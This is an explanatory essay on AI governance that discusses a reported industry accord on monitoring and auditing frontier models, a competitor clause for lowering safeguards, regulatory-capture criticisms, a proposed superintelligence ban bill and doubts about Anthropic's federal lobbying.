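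Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, though the government may later turn its measures into law.

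In that description, the accord covers how companies check their safeguards but does not set a minimum level for them. A company could follow all four steps and still lower its protections because of a rival, as long as its auditor confirmed that the lower protections worked as intended. The auditor and the board committee might object, however, and having an outside auditor examine a decision to use OpenAI's clause would be an improvement even if the auditor could not stop it.

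The companies could agree on common standards at their regular meetings. With a shared standard for adequate protection against cyber misuse, for instance, OpenAI could judge whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. But the companies could also agree on low standards.

### Critics who see incumbents protecting themselves

Some critics think common rules would mainly help the largest companies, and they worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the people or rules meant to restrain it. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) criticised a separate White House framework that the government had kept confidential and shared only with the biggest developers. The framework would give the government early access to advanced models. The signatories warned that this could "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and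 open-source laboratories.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collected objections to Amodei's principles. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They argued that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, official approval could weaken safeguards more than a competitor clause does, because a company with approval could say it had met the standard, while a company that lowered its protections under its own clause would have to defend that choice.

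Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In September, they introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. If it passed, American companies would have little use for a competitor clause at the highest levels of capability. Amodei continues to call a pause infeasible and undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

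Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. Amodei later proposed a much broader power. Anthropic has a better record in the states, where it supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, although none of the three, as enacted, is known to let officials block a release. Bullock suggested writing the strong federal bill that Amodei had described and seeing whether Anthropic would publicly support it.
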